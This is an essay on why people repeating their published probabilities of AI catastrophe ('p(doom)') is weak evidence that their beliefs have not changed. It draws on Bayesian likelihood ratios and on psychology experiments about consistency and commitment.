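# Why restated public AI risk numbers are weak evidence of unchanged belief

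## Published AI catastrophe probabilities and what repeating one seems to show

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. People usually give it as a percentage, so a p(doom) of 5 means one chance in twenty. Some people count only literal extinction as doom, while others, as Scribner explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The time frame varies too. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) lists death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after the arrival of AI with human-level or greater abilities, and says there are about ten more versions.

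A few people explain some of the reasoning behind their number. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, told an Australian broadcaster in July 2023 that he had arrived at around 20%. He based this partly on even odds that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and better than even odds that AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. More often, the speaker just gives a figure that feels about right.

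The term p(doom) seems to come from LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. In the earliest known use, a comment from May 2009, the programmer Tim Tyler asked why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated". Tyler doubted that such numbers were sincere. He remarked that "Doom sells" and suspected that people who announced the end of the world wanted attention, or wanted to be the ones who saved it.

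For the next fourteen years, p(doom) was mostly shorthand among AI researchers and readers of forums like LessWrong. Some of them disliked it, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the people most worried about AI. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up AI timelines at parties, and that they had then started swapping p(doom) instead.

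After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, journalists began asking for such estimates. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), told the Bankless podcast that the chance of doom soon after human-level AI might be as high as 50-50. Fortune (2023) reported his estimate. Hinton, another neural network pioneer, left Google that spring and gave his own warnings. In May the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Conversation treated this as the peak of that year's worry. By July, Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been offering p(doom) predictions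 for months.

In December the *New York Times* called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic", and Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) said that a high number made you a "doomer". Within a year of p(doom) reaching the newspapers, a person's number had come to signal which camp they belonged to as well as how likely they thought catastrophe was.

### The same figures, three years on

Many of the people who gave numbers or verdicts in that period still had much the same ones attached to them in 2025 and 2026. Four cases:

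- Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was on record above 80% in December 2023. The table in Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, has him above 80% in September 2026.
- Geoffrey Hinton gave CNN a range of 10% to 20% in August 2026, the range that Fortune had reported from an earlier broadcast interview.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and the coverage of September 2026 still had him at 10% to 25%.
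- Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). A year later he called the threat "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. In October 2026 he was at "zero concerns", in the words of Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

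These cases include both restatements and reprints. Hinton and LeCun each made a restatement, saying again roughly what they had said before. The Hendrycks figure looks like a reprint, an old number in a new article, because Shendruk's table gives no date for it and no sign that Hendrycks had repeated it. The two are hard to tell apart without looking closely. Both contribute to persistence, which means that estimates stated at one date are still in circulation at a later one.

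The persistence of published AI risk estimates became a concern during one week in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

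Coxon's post passed 110 million views. Within two days, Hinton had told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that they could relax about extinction by 2030. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Harford observed that the term was "suddenly mainstream" and admitted to not knowing why this tweet had drawn such a strong reaction when insiders had been saying similar things for years. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had also started reading about the subject, remarked in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years was not an extreme view in some circles.

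To show that Hubinger's new estimate was not an outlier, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cited older ones: Hinton's 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%" and Amodei's 25% from the year before. It concluded that influential people had held this position for years. Later, the same article noted that the conditions underlying those estimates had "changed dramatically in just a year", with large jumps in AI systems' ability to work on their own, hack and do AI research.

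These two observations have at least two possible explanations. Hinton, Musk and Amodei may have expected everything that happened, and so had no reason to change their beliefs. Or they may have changed their beliefs but kept giving the same numbers in public.

### From a belief to an entry in a table

When someone repeats a probability of AI catastrophe, people usually infer that the person's belief hasn't changed. Hardly anyone spells this out, because the present tense implies it when people write that Hendrycks *has* a p(doom) above 80% or that Musk's *is* about 20%. The inference has some basis, since people who say the same thing twice generally mean it both times.

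But the inference conflates four things: a person's private belief, their decision whether to say anything about it publicly, their stated estimate, and the number kept in the public record. Readers can see a change in belief only if the person speaks publicly, states a different estimate, and the record keeps the new number.

A person's belief about AI risk may not be a number. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling", which presumably applies to his own 10% to 20%. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, normally without having learned anything in between, and that readers should credit his percentages with half a significant figure. If someone's fresh guesses vary that much, giving the same figure in interview after interview suggests that they are remembering an earlier answer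 rather than estimating again. That isn't dishonest, but a remembered answer is weaker evidence of what they believe now than a fresh one.

People also choose what to say publicly about risk. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting to fear in private. Coxon is one witness to conversations that outsiders can't check, and had just quit in protest. But Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic and had not quit, added that concern generally rises with seniority there, which is consistent with Coxon's claim. Critics of the companies suspect instead that people there express more alarm in public than in private. Axios noted that many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Both suspicions might be right about different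 people. Either way, people choose whether to release a number, and Harford gives several reasons for doing so that have little to do with accuracy: making conversation, getting attention, and building a reputation.

People can also discuss AI risk publicly without giving a number. Christiano returned to the subject in the same week of September 2026, when he announced a move to a safety role at OpenAI. Semafor described him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, and quoted him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He seems to have become more worried. But neither Semafor nor Axios quoted a percentage from him, so anyone who tracks p(doom) by collecting percentages would still have his 50% from May 2023 and would conclude that his view hadn't changed.

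The published numbers are also often too coarse to show a change in belief. Hubinger said "more than 10%". If his belief rose from 11% to 60% over the next three years, he could repeat that sentence each September without saying anything false. Hendrycks's "above 80%" would still be true if his belief rose from 81% to 99%, which would cut the implied chance of things going well from about one in five to one in a hundred. Hinton's range is narrower, but the top of it is still double the bottom.

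Published accounts of a probability can also misstate it. Hubinger's tweet gave a horizon of a decade, which from September 2026 runs to 2036. Eight days later, Shendruk quoted the tweet correctly, then restated it a few sentences on as a chance of more than 10% that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Hubinger hadn't made that claim, which is much stronger because it allows four years instead of ten. Coxon's deadline may have been mixed up with Hubinger's percentage.

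Musk's estimate also varied between reports that month, from "around 20%" in Scribner to "as high as 20%" in Axios and 10% to 30% in Shendruk. A reader who saw these in sequence might think Musk was wavering, when three journalists had simply summarised him differently. Fortune drew a 50-50 chance of doom from Christiano's 2023 podcast remarks. By that December, Business Insider, also citing a podcast, had him at a 10% to 20% chance of AI taking over and killing most humans. Both figures can be accurate because they are answers to different questions, but an editor with room for one number has to pick. Sometimes a number is published for someone who gave essentially none. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the risk in October 2025 as big enough to take seriously. Shendruk's table lists this as ">0%", which would stay correct after almost any change of mind. The table also lists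 Yudkowsky, who asked people to stop trading these figures, at ">95%".

### What follows if the inference is weak

The objection to this inference is that a repeated number is weak evidence of unchanged belief, meaning that it would appear nearly as often if the belief had changed as if it hadn't. If a café's owner updates its website every Monday, seeing last year's price there is good evidence that coffee still costs the same. If nobody has edited the site since it launched, the same price is hardly evidence at all, because it would still be there if the café had started charging more.

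Although a repeated estimate is only weak evidence that someone's belief is unchanged, it isn't evidence that the belief has changed either. Hearing Hinton say 10% to 20% again is no reason to suppose that he secretly thinks 60%, or 1%. Anyone who wants to argue that he has changed his mind needs separate evidence.

These points hold whether or not the estimates are good forecasts. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Scribner says there is no scientific way to work out the odds. They may well be right, but a hunch can still accurately report what someone believes, and that report can become outdated if the belief changes. Whether Amodei's figure is a sound forecast is therefore a separate question from whether he still believes it.

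The argument that reputation can keep people from revising their numbers has to apply to low estimates as well as high ones, whether or not one agrees with them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is on record at 0%. That figure has stood since 2024, and it is no better evidence of his current view than the 80% that has stood since 2023 is of Hendrycks's.

LeCun is the more interesting sceptic because he gave the same answer after his circumstances changed. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta. By October 2026 he had left and founded his own company, AMI Labs, and he was still dismissing the danger. That counts a little against the idea that Meta's interests kept him from changing his position. But he still runs an AI company, he has been quoted for three years calling the whole idea ridiculous, and he described Amodei as "deluded" in the interview with Forlini. It would be awkward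 for him to announce that he now puts the risk at 5%, and about as awkward for Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to do the same.

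## How far a repeated number should move an observer

If LeCun and Yudkowsky would both find it awkward to announce a new number, then hearing the old one from them again is weaker evidence of unchanged belief than it looks. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for adjusting a probability to new evidence, the strength of that evidence is given by the likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the person would repeat the number if their belief hadn't changed, divided by the probability that they would repeat it if it had. An observer has to guess both probabilities.

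Write U for "the belief is unchanged", C for "the belief has changed" and R for "the person restates the old number". P(R|U) is then the probability of a restatement from someone whose belief is unchanged. Applying Bayes' theorem to U and to C, and dividing one by the other, gives:

P(U|R) / P(C|R) = [P(R|U) P(U) / P(R)] ÷ [P(R|C) P(C) / P(R)] = [P(U) / P(C)] × [P(R|U) / P(R|C)]

An observer who hears a number restated should multiply their prior odds that the belief is unchanged by the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains this ratio through medical tests, where it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A test that comes back positive for 95% of sick people is useless if it also comes back positive for 95% of healthy ones. Here a restatement is the positive result, and the false positives are people who have changed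 their minds but repeat the old number.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a reprint comes close to that.

### What counts as a change

Hardly anyone's belief stays exactly the same for three years, so "changed" has to mean a shift of at least a stated size. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *My AI Opinions* that he had put his p(doom) at 20% before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. By June 2026 he gave a 40% chance that the US and China would agree to a well-designed pause in time, and he noted that this ought to lower his figure, perhaps to 12%.

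In *My AI Opinions*, he kept his p(doom) at 20%. He thought a pause was more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and that it would mostly postpone the danger, which does not lower p(doom). He wrote that his real figure was probably a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it once he allowed for one, but he rounded both to 20% because people get annoyed by numbers like 18%. He also conceded that this might be "over-attachment to a certain number with socially useful properties".

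Alexander's belief changed if a shift of a few percentage points counts, but not if the odds must at least double or halve. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and half of that is 1 to 8, or about 11%, so even the drop to 12% would have fallen just short of halving the odds.

Odds are a better measure here than percentage points. Moves from 10% to 29% and from 80% to 99% are both 19 points, but the first multiplies the odds of doom by less than four and the second by almost 25.

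The likelihood ratio also depends on the size of the shift. Someone whose estimate has moved by two points will nearly always repeat the old number, but someone who has moved from 20% to 60% is less likely to. So when Hinton repeats his estimate of 10% to 20%, that is decent evidence that he hasn't moved to 70%, but almost no evidence that he hasn't drifted from 13% to 17%.

### A worked example

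Suppose a person's belief has "changed" if the odds they assign have at least doubled or halved since they first gave a number. A reporter asks for the number again, and the person gives either the old one or a clearly different one. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The observer starts out 50% confident that a person's belief is unchanged. A person whose belief is unchanged repeats the number with probability 0.95, and the remaining 5% allows for bad memory, a gloomy mood or a slightly different question. If little discourages people from revising their numbers, a person whose belief has changed might repeat the old number with probability only 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5, so the observer ends up about 90% confident that the belief is unchanged.

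If changing a published number is embarrassing, or the reporter reads out the old one first, the chance that someone whose belief has changed still repeats the number might rise from 0.1 to 0.6. The ratio then falls to 0.95 / 0.6 = 1.58, and the observer ends up about 61% confident that the belief is unchanged.

| | Little pressure | Strong pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a changed person restates | 0.1 | 0.6 |
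| Likelihood ratio of a restatement, in favour of "unchanged" | 9.5 | 1.58 |
| Probability of "unchanged" after a restatement | 90% | 61% |
| Likelihood ratio of a revision, in favour of "changed" | 18 | 8 |
| Probability of "unchanged" after a revision | 5% | 11% |

The observer started at 50%, so the restatement added only 11 points to reach that 61%. Someone who started at 20%, because they thought few people could have watched the last three years of AI without changing their minds, would reach only 28%, and someone who started at 80% would reach 86%. Under strong pressure, the restatement does very little to settle their disagreement.

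### Why a revision is stronger evidence

Under the same strong pressure, someone whose belief has changed revises their public number with probability 0.4, and someone whose belief has not changed does so with probability 0.05. A public revision is therefore eight times as likely if the belief has changed, and it raises the observer's probability of a change from 50% to 89%. This is a shift of 39 points, compared with 11 for the restatement.

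The difference comes from how often restatements and revisions happen. Before the interview, the observer should expect a restatement 77.5% of the time (the average of 0.95 and 0.6) and a revision 22.5% of the time. The common small moves towards "unchanged" have to balance the rare large moves towards "changed". Otherwise the observer could predict the average direction of the move and should have moved already. Nearly all of the asymmetry comes from the pressure. With little pressure, restatements and revisions are about equally likely, and a restatement moves the observer by about 40 points and a revision by about 45.

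Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, makes a related argument about foreign policy, building on a 1985 model by Calvert. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. If the most hawkish adviser opposes a war, the president should probably listen. A p(doom) of 5% from Yudkowsky or 30% from Andreessen would be striking for the same reason.

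The ratio of 8 for a revision assumes that people whose beliefs haven't changed almost never give a new number. Christiano's remark that he might say 33% one day and 66% another suggests that some of them would. If people with unchanged beliefs gave a clearly different number one time in five, the ratio would drop to 2. A revision that serves the speaker's interests is also weaker evidence of changed belief than one that goes against them. A chief executive, for example, has a reason to lower an estimate just before a share offering whether or not the belief has changed.

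### Five restatements or one

People who have given the same number for years have usually given it many times, but those repetitions aren't independent, so their evidence doesn't simply add up. If they were independent, five restatements under strong pressure would have a combined ratio of 1.58 to the fifth power, or about 10. That would move the observer from 50% to about 91%, slightly more than a single restatement from someone under little pressure would.

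But it's more plausible that the same thing keeps a changed person from revising each time than that they have a fresh 60% chance of restating at every interview, as independence would require. Suppose that six out of ten changed people have a lasting reason to repeat the old number at every interview, and the other four revise at the first. Suppose too that the few unchanged people who would give a different number also do so at the first interview. Then anyone who restates the number once will restate it in every later interview, whether or not their belief has changed, so restatements two to five have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and leave the observer at 61%.

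Most real cases fall between these two. Pressure from a reputation can last for decades and pressure from a job for a few years, while pressure from an interviewer reading out the old figure lasts only for that interview. When the pressure is partly lasting, each restatement adds some evidence, but less than the one before. A restatement made after a pressure has gone, like LeCun's after he left Meta, is stronger evidence than another one made under it.

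Old restatements can't rule out a recent change of belief. Someone who changed their mind in the summer of 2026 would have been just as likely to repeat their number in 2024 as someone who didn't.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where n sources have errors of the same typical size and every pair of errors has correlation r, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.8, five sources are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a million are worth 1.25. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), a model of people who learn by watching one another, relies on the same limit. When all the signals share enough of their error, the amount anyone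 can learn from them is bounded, however many there are. Restatements have a similar limit, although the formula doesn't apply to them exactly because they are yes-or-no events rather than measurements.

People are bad at allowing for dependence between reports, even when they can see exactly where it comes from. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy but unbiased estimate. One group saw the four independent estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages (A with B, A with C, and A with D), from which they could work out the original four estimates.

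Suppose A's estimate is 40 and the other three are 80. The average of the four is 70. Someone who averages the numbers they receive (40, 60, 60 and 60) gets 55, because each 60 already includes A's low estimate and so they have counted it several times.

On a scale from 0 (fully correcting for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it completely), the median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who did not. Raising the stakes only lowered the 0.68 median to 0.65, but Enke and Zimmermann found a median of zero in a simpler version of the problem. *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) reports another experiment, in which people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones.

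One person's answers to the same question in successive interviews are presumably strongly correlated, so readers are likely to give them too much weight. Newspaper readers also have a harder task than the people in the laboratory, because nobody gives them a diagram of who copied whom. When six outlets carry Hinton's range from one broadcast, a reader may see six articles about a single restatement.

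### Good and bad news can cancel out

Even if the observer becomes confident that someone's belief is the same as it was in 2023, later developments may have affected it. If one development doubles the odds of doom and another halves them, someone who started at 20% and took both seriously would still be at 20%.

Recent news about AI has given reasons both to raise and to lower estimates of risk. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes capabilities improving exponentially and models scoring better on several measures of alignment as they become more capable. It concludes that the improvement in alignment isn't enough to match the higher stakes. Someone who thought the improvement was just about enough could reasonably have kept the same p(doom) throughout.

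*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) explains in unusual detail why its estimate rose from 3.38% a year earlier. Robins builds the estimate from a list of claims, any of which would undermine the case for doom, and gives most of them a probability. Over the year, Robins became more pessimistic about two of them, lowering the chance that human-level AI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5% and the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness with it from 30% to 15%. Robins became more optimistic about another, raising the chance that people would spot a dangerous AI and stop it from 20% to 30%, because a run of alarming but survivable incidents had made companies and governments pay attention. Six other probabilities didn't change. Together, the changes raised the estimate that Robins gets from these claims alone from 37.5% to 42.2%.

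Most of the jump in the headline figure came from a change in how Robins adjusted the result. A year earlier, Robins had cut it by more than a factor of ten, partly out of deference to forecasters and AI developers who seemed less worried, but later decided that this was a mistake. With the same proportional cut as before, the published number would have risen from 3.38% to roughly 4%. A reader who saw only that change would have thought that the year's events had hardly affected Robins's view.

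An unchanged probability can also rest on far more evidence than it used to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 750 of 1,000 random draws from an urn come up red, so a reasonable person puts the chance of red at 75%. Someone who had seen three reds in four draws might also say 75%. After the other 996 draws, that person's estimate could still be 75%, but one more black ball would now make almost no difference to it.

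Hinton, Musk and Amodei kept the same figures while AI systems improved enormously. Even if they hadn't expected all of that improvement, reassuring news could also have offset it, so their steady figures don't rule out that the progress gave them reason to worry more.

### Where each kind of pressure enters the ratio

A person whose belief has changed may still give the old number due to consistency pressure (the pull to keep to a position because one has already stated it), the harm that revising it could do to their reputation, or anchoring (the pull of a number that someone has just mentioned). Each of these raises P(R|C), the denominator of the ratio, which is how the 0.1 in the example becomes 0.6. Rounding and wide ranges have the same effect.

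Selection works differently, by changing which answers an observer sees. The example assumed that everyone asked gave an answer and that someone published it. In it, four in ten of the people whose beliefs had changed would have revised their numbers. If those people stop giving interviews instead, the public record will contain almost nothing but restatements, even though people repeat numbers they no longer believe no more often than before.

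## The pull to stay consistent with a public statement

Consistency pressure can start with a single interview. A reporter asks a researcher for a p(doom), the researcher says 20%, and the number becomes publicly associated with them. When an impressive new AI system comes out, they may ask themselves whether it is compatible with 20%, rather than what number they would give if they had never stated one. In the next interview, they would have to explain any answer other than 20%.

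In *Cached Selves*, a 2009 LessWrong essay, Salamon and Rayhawk argued that people build a self-image from what they remember saying and doing, and then go on believing whatever fits it. Even someone who makes a few remarks in favour of a group's position just to be liked is liable to end up holding that position. Salamon and Rayhawk thought this was most likely when nothing obvious had forced the remarks, because the speaker then has no explanation for them other than believing them.

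If they were right, some of the insiders who, by Coxon's account, tone down their fears about AI risk for the press should by now believe the toned-down version.

### Changed belief or changed report

Suppose a researcher publicly put AI risk at 20% in 2023, and the evidence since then would have raised their estimate to 40% if they had never given a number. Having said 20% might keep their belief there, for example by making reassuring news seem more convincing than alarming news. Or they might come to believe 40% but keep saying 20%. They would give the same number in interviews either way, so listeners couldn't tell which had happened.

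A public statement can make a researcher more likely to keep believing 20%, or only more likely to keep saying it. An observer who concludes that the researcher still believes 20% is right in the first case and wrong in the second. If public statements make people keep their beliefs, unchanged beliefs are more common, which raises the observer's prior. An observer who starts out 80% confident that the belief is unchanged, instead of 50%, and who thinks people are under little pressure to misreport, ends up 97% confident after a restatement. If public statements only affect what people report, those whose beliefs have changed are more likely to repeat the old number, which is why the observer's confidence fell from 90% to 61% in the earlier example.

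Still, a belief is weaker evidence about AI if it has stayed the same because of an old statement. Hinton gives the same range after three years of rapid progress. If the pressure to stay consistent has affected his belief, he may have weighed that progress less thoroughly than someone who had never announced a range, so his repeating the range is weaker evidence that the progress didn't change the odds.

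Anonymous surveys can partly test whether people repeat an old number because they still believe it or because they have an audience. In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience's opinion and return to their own once the audience has gone. Someone who keeps to an old number for the audience's sake should similarly move to their current belief when answering anonymously. Asking speakers why they repeat a number may not help much because, as Tetlock noted, people sometimes shift towards an audience without realising it.

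### Commitments that other people can see

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, compared commitments that other people could see with commitments that nobody could. They asked 101 students which of three lines was as long as a fourth, an easy task adapted from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. In one version, each student sat behind a partition and watched lights that supposedly showed three other students' answers. An accomplice controlled the lights, which all showed the same wrong line in 24 of the 36 trials.

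Some students wrote nothing down before they saw the lights, while others first wrote down their own answer in one of three ways. Deutsch and Gerard then counted how often each student went along with the wrong answer.

| What the student did before seeing the others' answers | Average errors, out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each trial | 3.90 |
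| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |

Signing a sheet cut the errors by about three-quarters. Writing on the wiped pad, which nobody else could ever read, cut them by a third, a little under half the effect of signing. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students with unsigned sheets had behaved as though someone might read them, because the writing stayed on the page.

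Each of these groups had only 11 to 13 students, and the pattern wasn't fully consistent. When the accomplices sat in the same room and spoke their answers aloud, students who had signed their sheets made more errors (2.52) than students who had left them unsigned (1.67). Both groups made far fewer errors than students who had written nothing (7.08).

Sticking to their first answers made these students more accurate, because those answers were nearly always right and the group was wrong. Consistency could also make p(doom) estimates more accurate. A researcher who has publicly said 20% may find it easier to keep that estimate when colleagues laugh at it, or when everyone around them has moved to 60% because it is fashionable.

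### Thinking and learning after taking a stand

People can't check their answers to political questions by measurement, and the same is true of AI risk. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some expected to stay anonymous, while the rest expected to justify their positions to another participant in a taped discussion. Half wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and half wrote them down afterwards.

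Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the writer saw only one side of the issue, and a 3 meant that they recognised at least two. The order hardly mattered for people who expected to stay anonymous, who averaged 1.56 if they wrote their thoughts first and 1.64 if they took a position first. People who expected to face a partner whose views they didn't know averaged 2.05 if they wrote their thoughts first, but only 1.39 if they took a position first.

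Taking a position therefore simplified people's thinking only if they expected to defend that position. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted some simplification even without an audience, but didn't find it. The experimenters had promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, which suggests that the audience changed how people thought as well as what they were willing to show. But people may also have used the writing to rehearse for the discussion. Tetlock and colleagues treated the two explanations as complementary.

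An interviewer who asks for a p(doom) and then for the reasons puts the speaker in the worst of these situations, because the speaker then has to defend a stated position to an audience. Someone who works through the arguments before choosing a number, as Robins did, is closer to the people who averaged 2.05. But the US National Academies list studies in which accountability improved the calibration of people's probability estimates, as well as studies in which it made people more defensive.

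A commitment can also affect which evidence people look for. *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions* (Jonas, 2001) found that people who had made a preliminary decision preferred information that supported it. The preference was stronger when the information came one item at a time, as AI news does, than when people could see all of it at once. Apparently, people who saw the items one by one kept thinking about their decision and became more committed to it.

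The closest laboratory parallel to stating a p(doom) is probably an experiment in *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011). In it, 54 people estimated how many peas were in a bowl and could earn up to €10 for accuracy. The answer was 3,000. One group wrote down a first estimate, which an experimenter came over to record, while the other group just looked at the bowl. Everyone then received a tip that an earlier group's average guess had been 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth.

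Of the people who had only looked, 54% gave a final answer within about 300 of the tip, compared with 28% of those who had already given an estimate. The second group's final answers were also an average of 512 peas further from the truth. Adopting the tip would have improved most of their first estimates, since only five of the 28 were closer to the true count of 3,000 than the tip of 2,615 was. Those who changed their estimates moved towards the tip, but many stayed at or near their first number.

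The groups were small, and the tip may have influenced people in the second group more simply because it was the only number in front of them. Still, repeating an estimate they no longer believed would have cost these people money. That makes it more likely that the commitment affected their beliefs, although some of them may have been willing to pay a little to look consistent. Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 explanation emphasised observers, but in *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018) they attributed the neglect of new information to an internal desire to act consistently.

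### When observers reward consistency

In another of the 2011 experiments, the pressure to stay consistent seems to have affected mainly what people reported. People had one minute per page to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared on each of two pages of text. Each page contained 233, and people knew only that the number was the same on both. In the control group, 72 people were paid for accuracy. Another 64 were also paid for accuracy, but they knew that someone would later see the gap between their two estimates, though not the estimates themselves, and would use it to choose one of two people for a third task. The person chosen won €10.

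The average gap was 53.8 letters in the control group and 17.3 among people competing to be chosen. The competitors were right to expect a reward for consistency, because three-quarters of the choosers picked the person with the smaller gap.

Choosing people by the gap between their two estimates would have made sense in the control group, where people with smaller gaps also tended to be more accurate (the correlation between the gap and the total error was 0.43). Falk and Zimmermann found no significant relationship among the people competing for the prize, where bad estimators could repeat a number as easily as good ones. The later version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), also concluded that people act consistently because others value consistency as a sign of skill.

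The 2011 paper includes a simple model of when this happens. Some people know the right answer and others have only noisy evidence. Someone with noisy evidence makes a choice, then learns something that points the other way. They will repeat the original choice anyway if

α × β ≥ 1 − 2*l*

where α is the share of people who really know the answer, β is how much the person cares about looking like one of them (with the value of being right set at 1), and *l* is the probability they now give to their original choice. If half of people know the answer and the new evidence has cut someone's confidence in their first choice to 30%, the right-hand side is 0.4. They will stick with a choice that they think is probably wrong if β is at least 0.8, meaning that they care at least 80% as much about looking knowledgeable as about being right. If their confidence has only fallen to 45%, a β of 0.2 is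 enough. Small changes of mind are therefore the easiest to hide.

### How well the older findings have held up

*Cached Selves* relied heavily on older psychology, including a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith. They paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task had been interesting. The people who got $1 were more likely to say later that they had enjoyed it, supposedly because the payment was too small to explain the lie. Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of the payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, stressing to some that they could refuse and simply telling others to write it.

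In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested whether arguing for a policy moves people towards it, with 4,898 recruits in 39 laboratories. Students who felt free to refuse moved 1.00 points towards the policy they had defended, and students who were simply told to defend it moved 0.97, so the freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. Students who wrote about something neutral moved only 0.47 points, so arguing for a position did seem to shift people towards it, by a modest 0.3 standard deviations or so. The 1983 study being replicated had reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations with ten people per group.

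This weakens the explanation in *Cached Selves*, which depends on people noticing that nobody forced them to speak. It is less of a problem for the broader claim that what people say affects what they believe. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that the change in attitudes tends to support the core of the theory, while Vaidis stresses that the replication did not reproduce the effect of choice. A 2021 note at the top of *Cached Selves* says that most studies of priming, a related effect, have probably failed to replicate, and that readers shouldn't adopt the essay's advice based on the studies it cites.

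The claim that people double down on their own bad decisions has a similar history. In a 1976 experiment by Staw, people gave $10 million to one of two divisions of an imaginary company, or learned that a colleague had done so. They then saw how the division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. People put the most money into a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

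*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with 400 people. After bad results, those who had made the first choice gave their division $8.4 million on average, while those who had inherited it gave $7.0 million, so people did favour their own choices. But both groups gave less after bad results than after good ones, the opposite of what Staw had found. Personal responsibility had no clear effect in another of the paper's replications, which was about a bet on a late bus.

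These results suggest that commitment slows people's response to evidence but doesn't usually stop it. Commitment could plausibly explain why someone stays at 20% when they would otherwise have drifted to 30%. It is a much less plausible explanation if they have seen evidence that would have moved a newcomer to 80%.

### Do these results apply to p(doom)?

None of these experiments was about AI risk, but there are reasons to expect the pull on a p(doom) to be stronger. A percentage is short and easy to remember, and newspapers print it next to a person's name. It's also hard to prove wrong. Someone can count the peas to check an estimate, but another year without a catastrophe is compatible with almost any p(doom). People who ignored the tip about the peas lost money, whereas a researcher with an out-of-date p(doom) loses nothing obvious. Alexander, at least, suspected he was too attached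 to his 20%.

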